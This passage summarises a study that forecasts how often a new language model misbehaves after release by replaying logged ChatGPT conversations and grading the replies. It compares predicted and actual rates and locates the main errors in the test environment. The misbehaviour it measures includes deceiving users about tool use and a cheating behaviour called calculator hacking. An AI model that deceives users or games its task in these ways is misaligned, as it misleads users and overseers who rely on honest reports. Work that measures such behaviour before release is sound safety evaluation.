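A company with usage logs can avoid the gap between benchmark prompts and real ones by testing on its users' prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of a tool. After release, they applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations, giving them the outcomes that most transport studies lack.

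Across 60 pairs of misbehaviour type and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction, for GPT-5.4, was that a form of cheating called calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues then measured the two possible causes of error separately: the change in prompts and the test environment. For the prompts, they replayed both the old conversations and GPT-5.4's own and compared the results. For the environment, they compared the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with its real behaviour in them. The change in prompts alone would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors came from the environment, for example from tools that responded differently in the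 replay. The covariates had shifted only a little, but conditional independence had failed because the recorded conversation did not include everything that affected the reply.

The replays were also compared with a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than the baseline on only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and were not more accurate on average. Among the 11 types whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate on 8.

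Outsiders have no access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed prompts from WildChat. The predictions were weaker but still informative.
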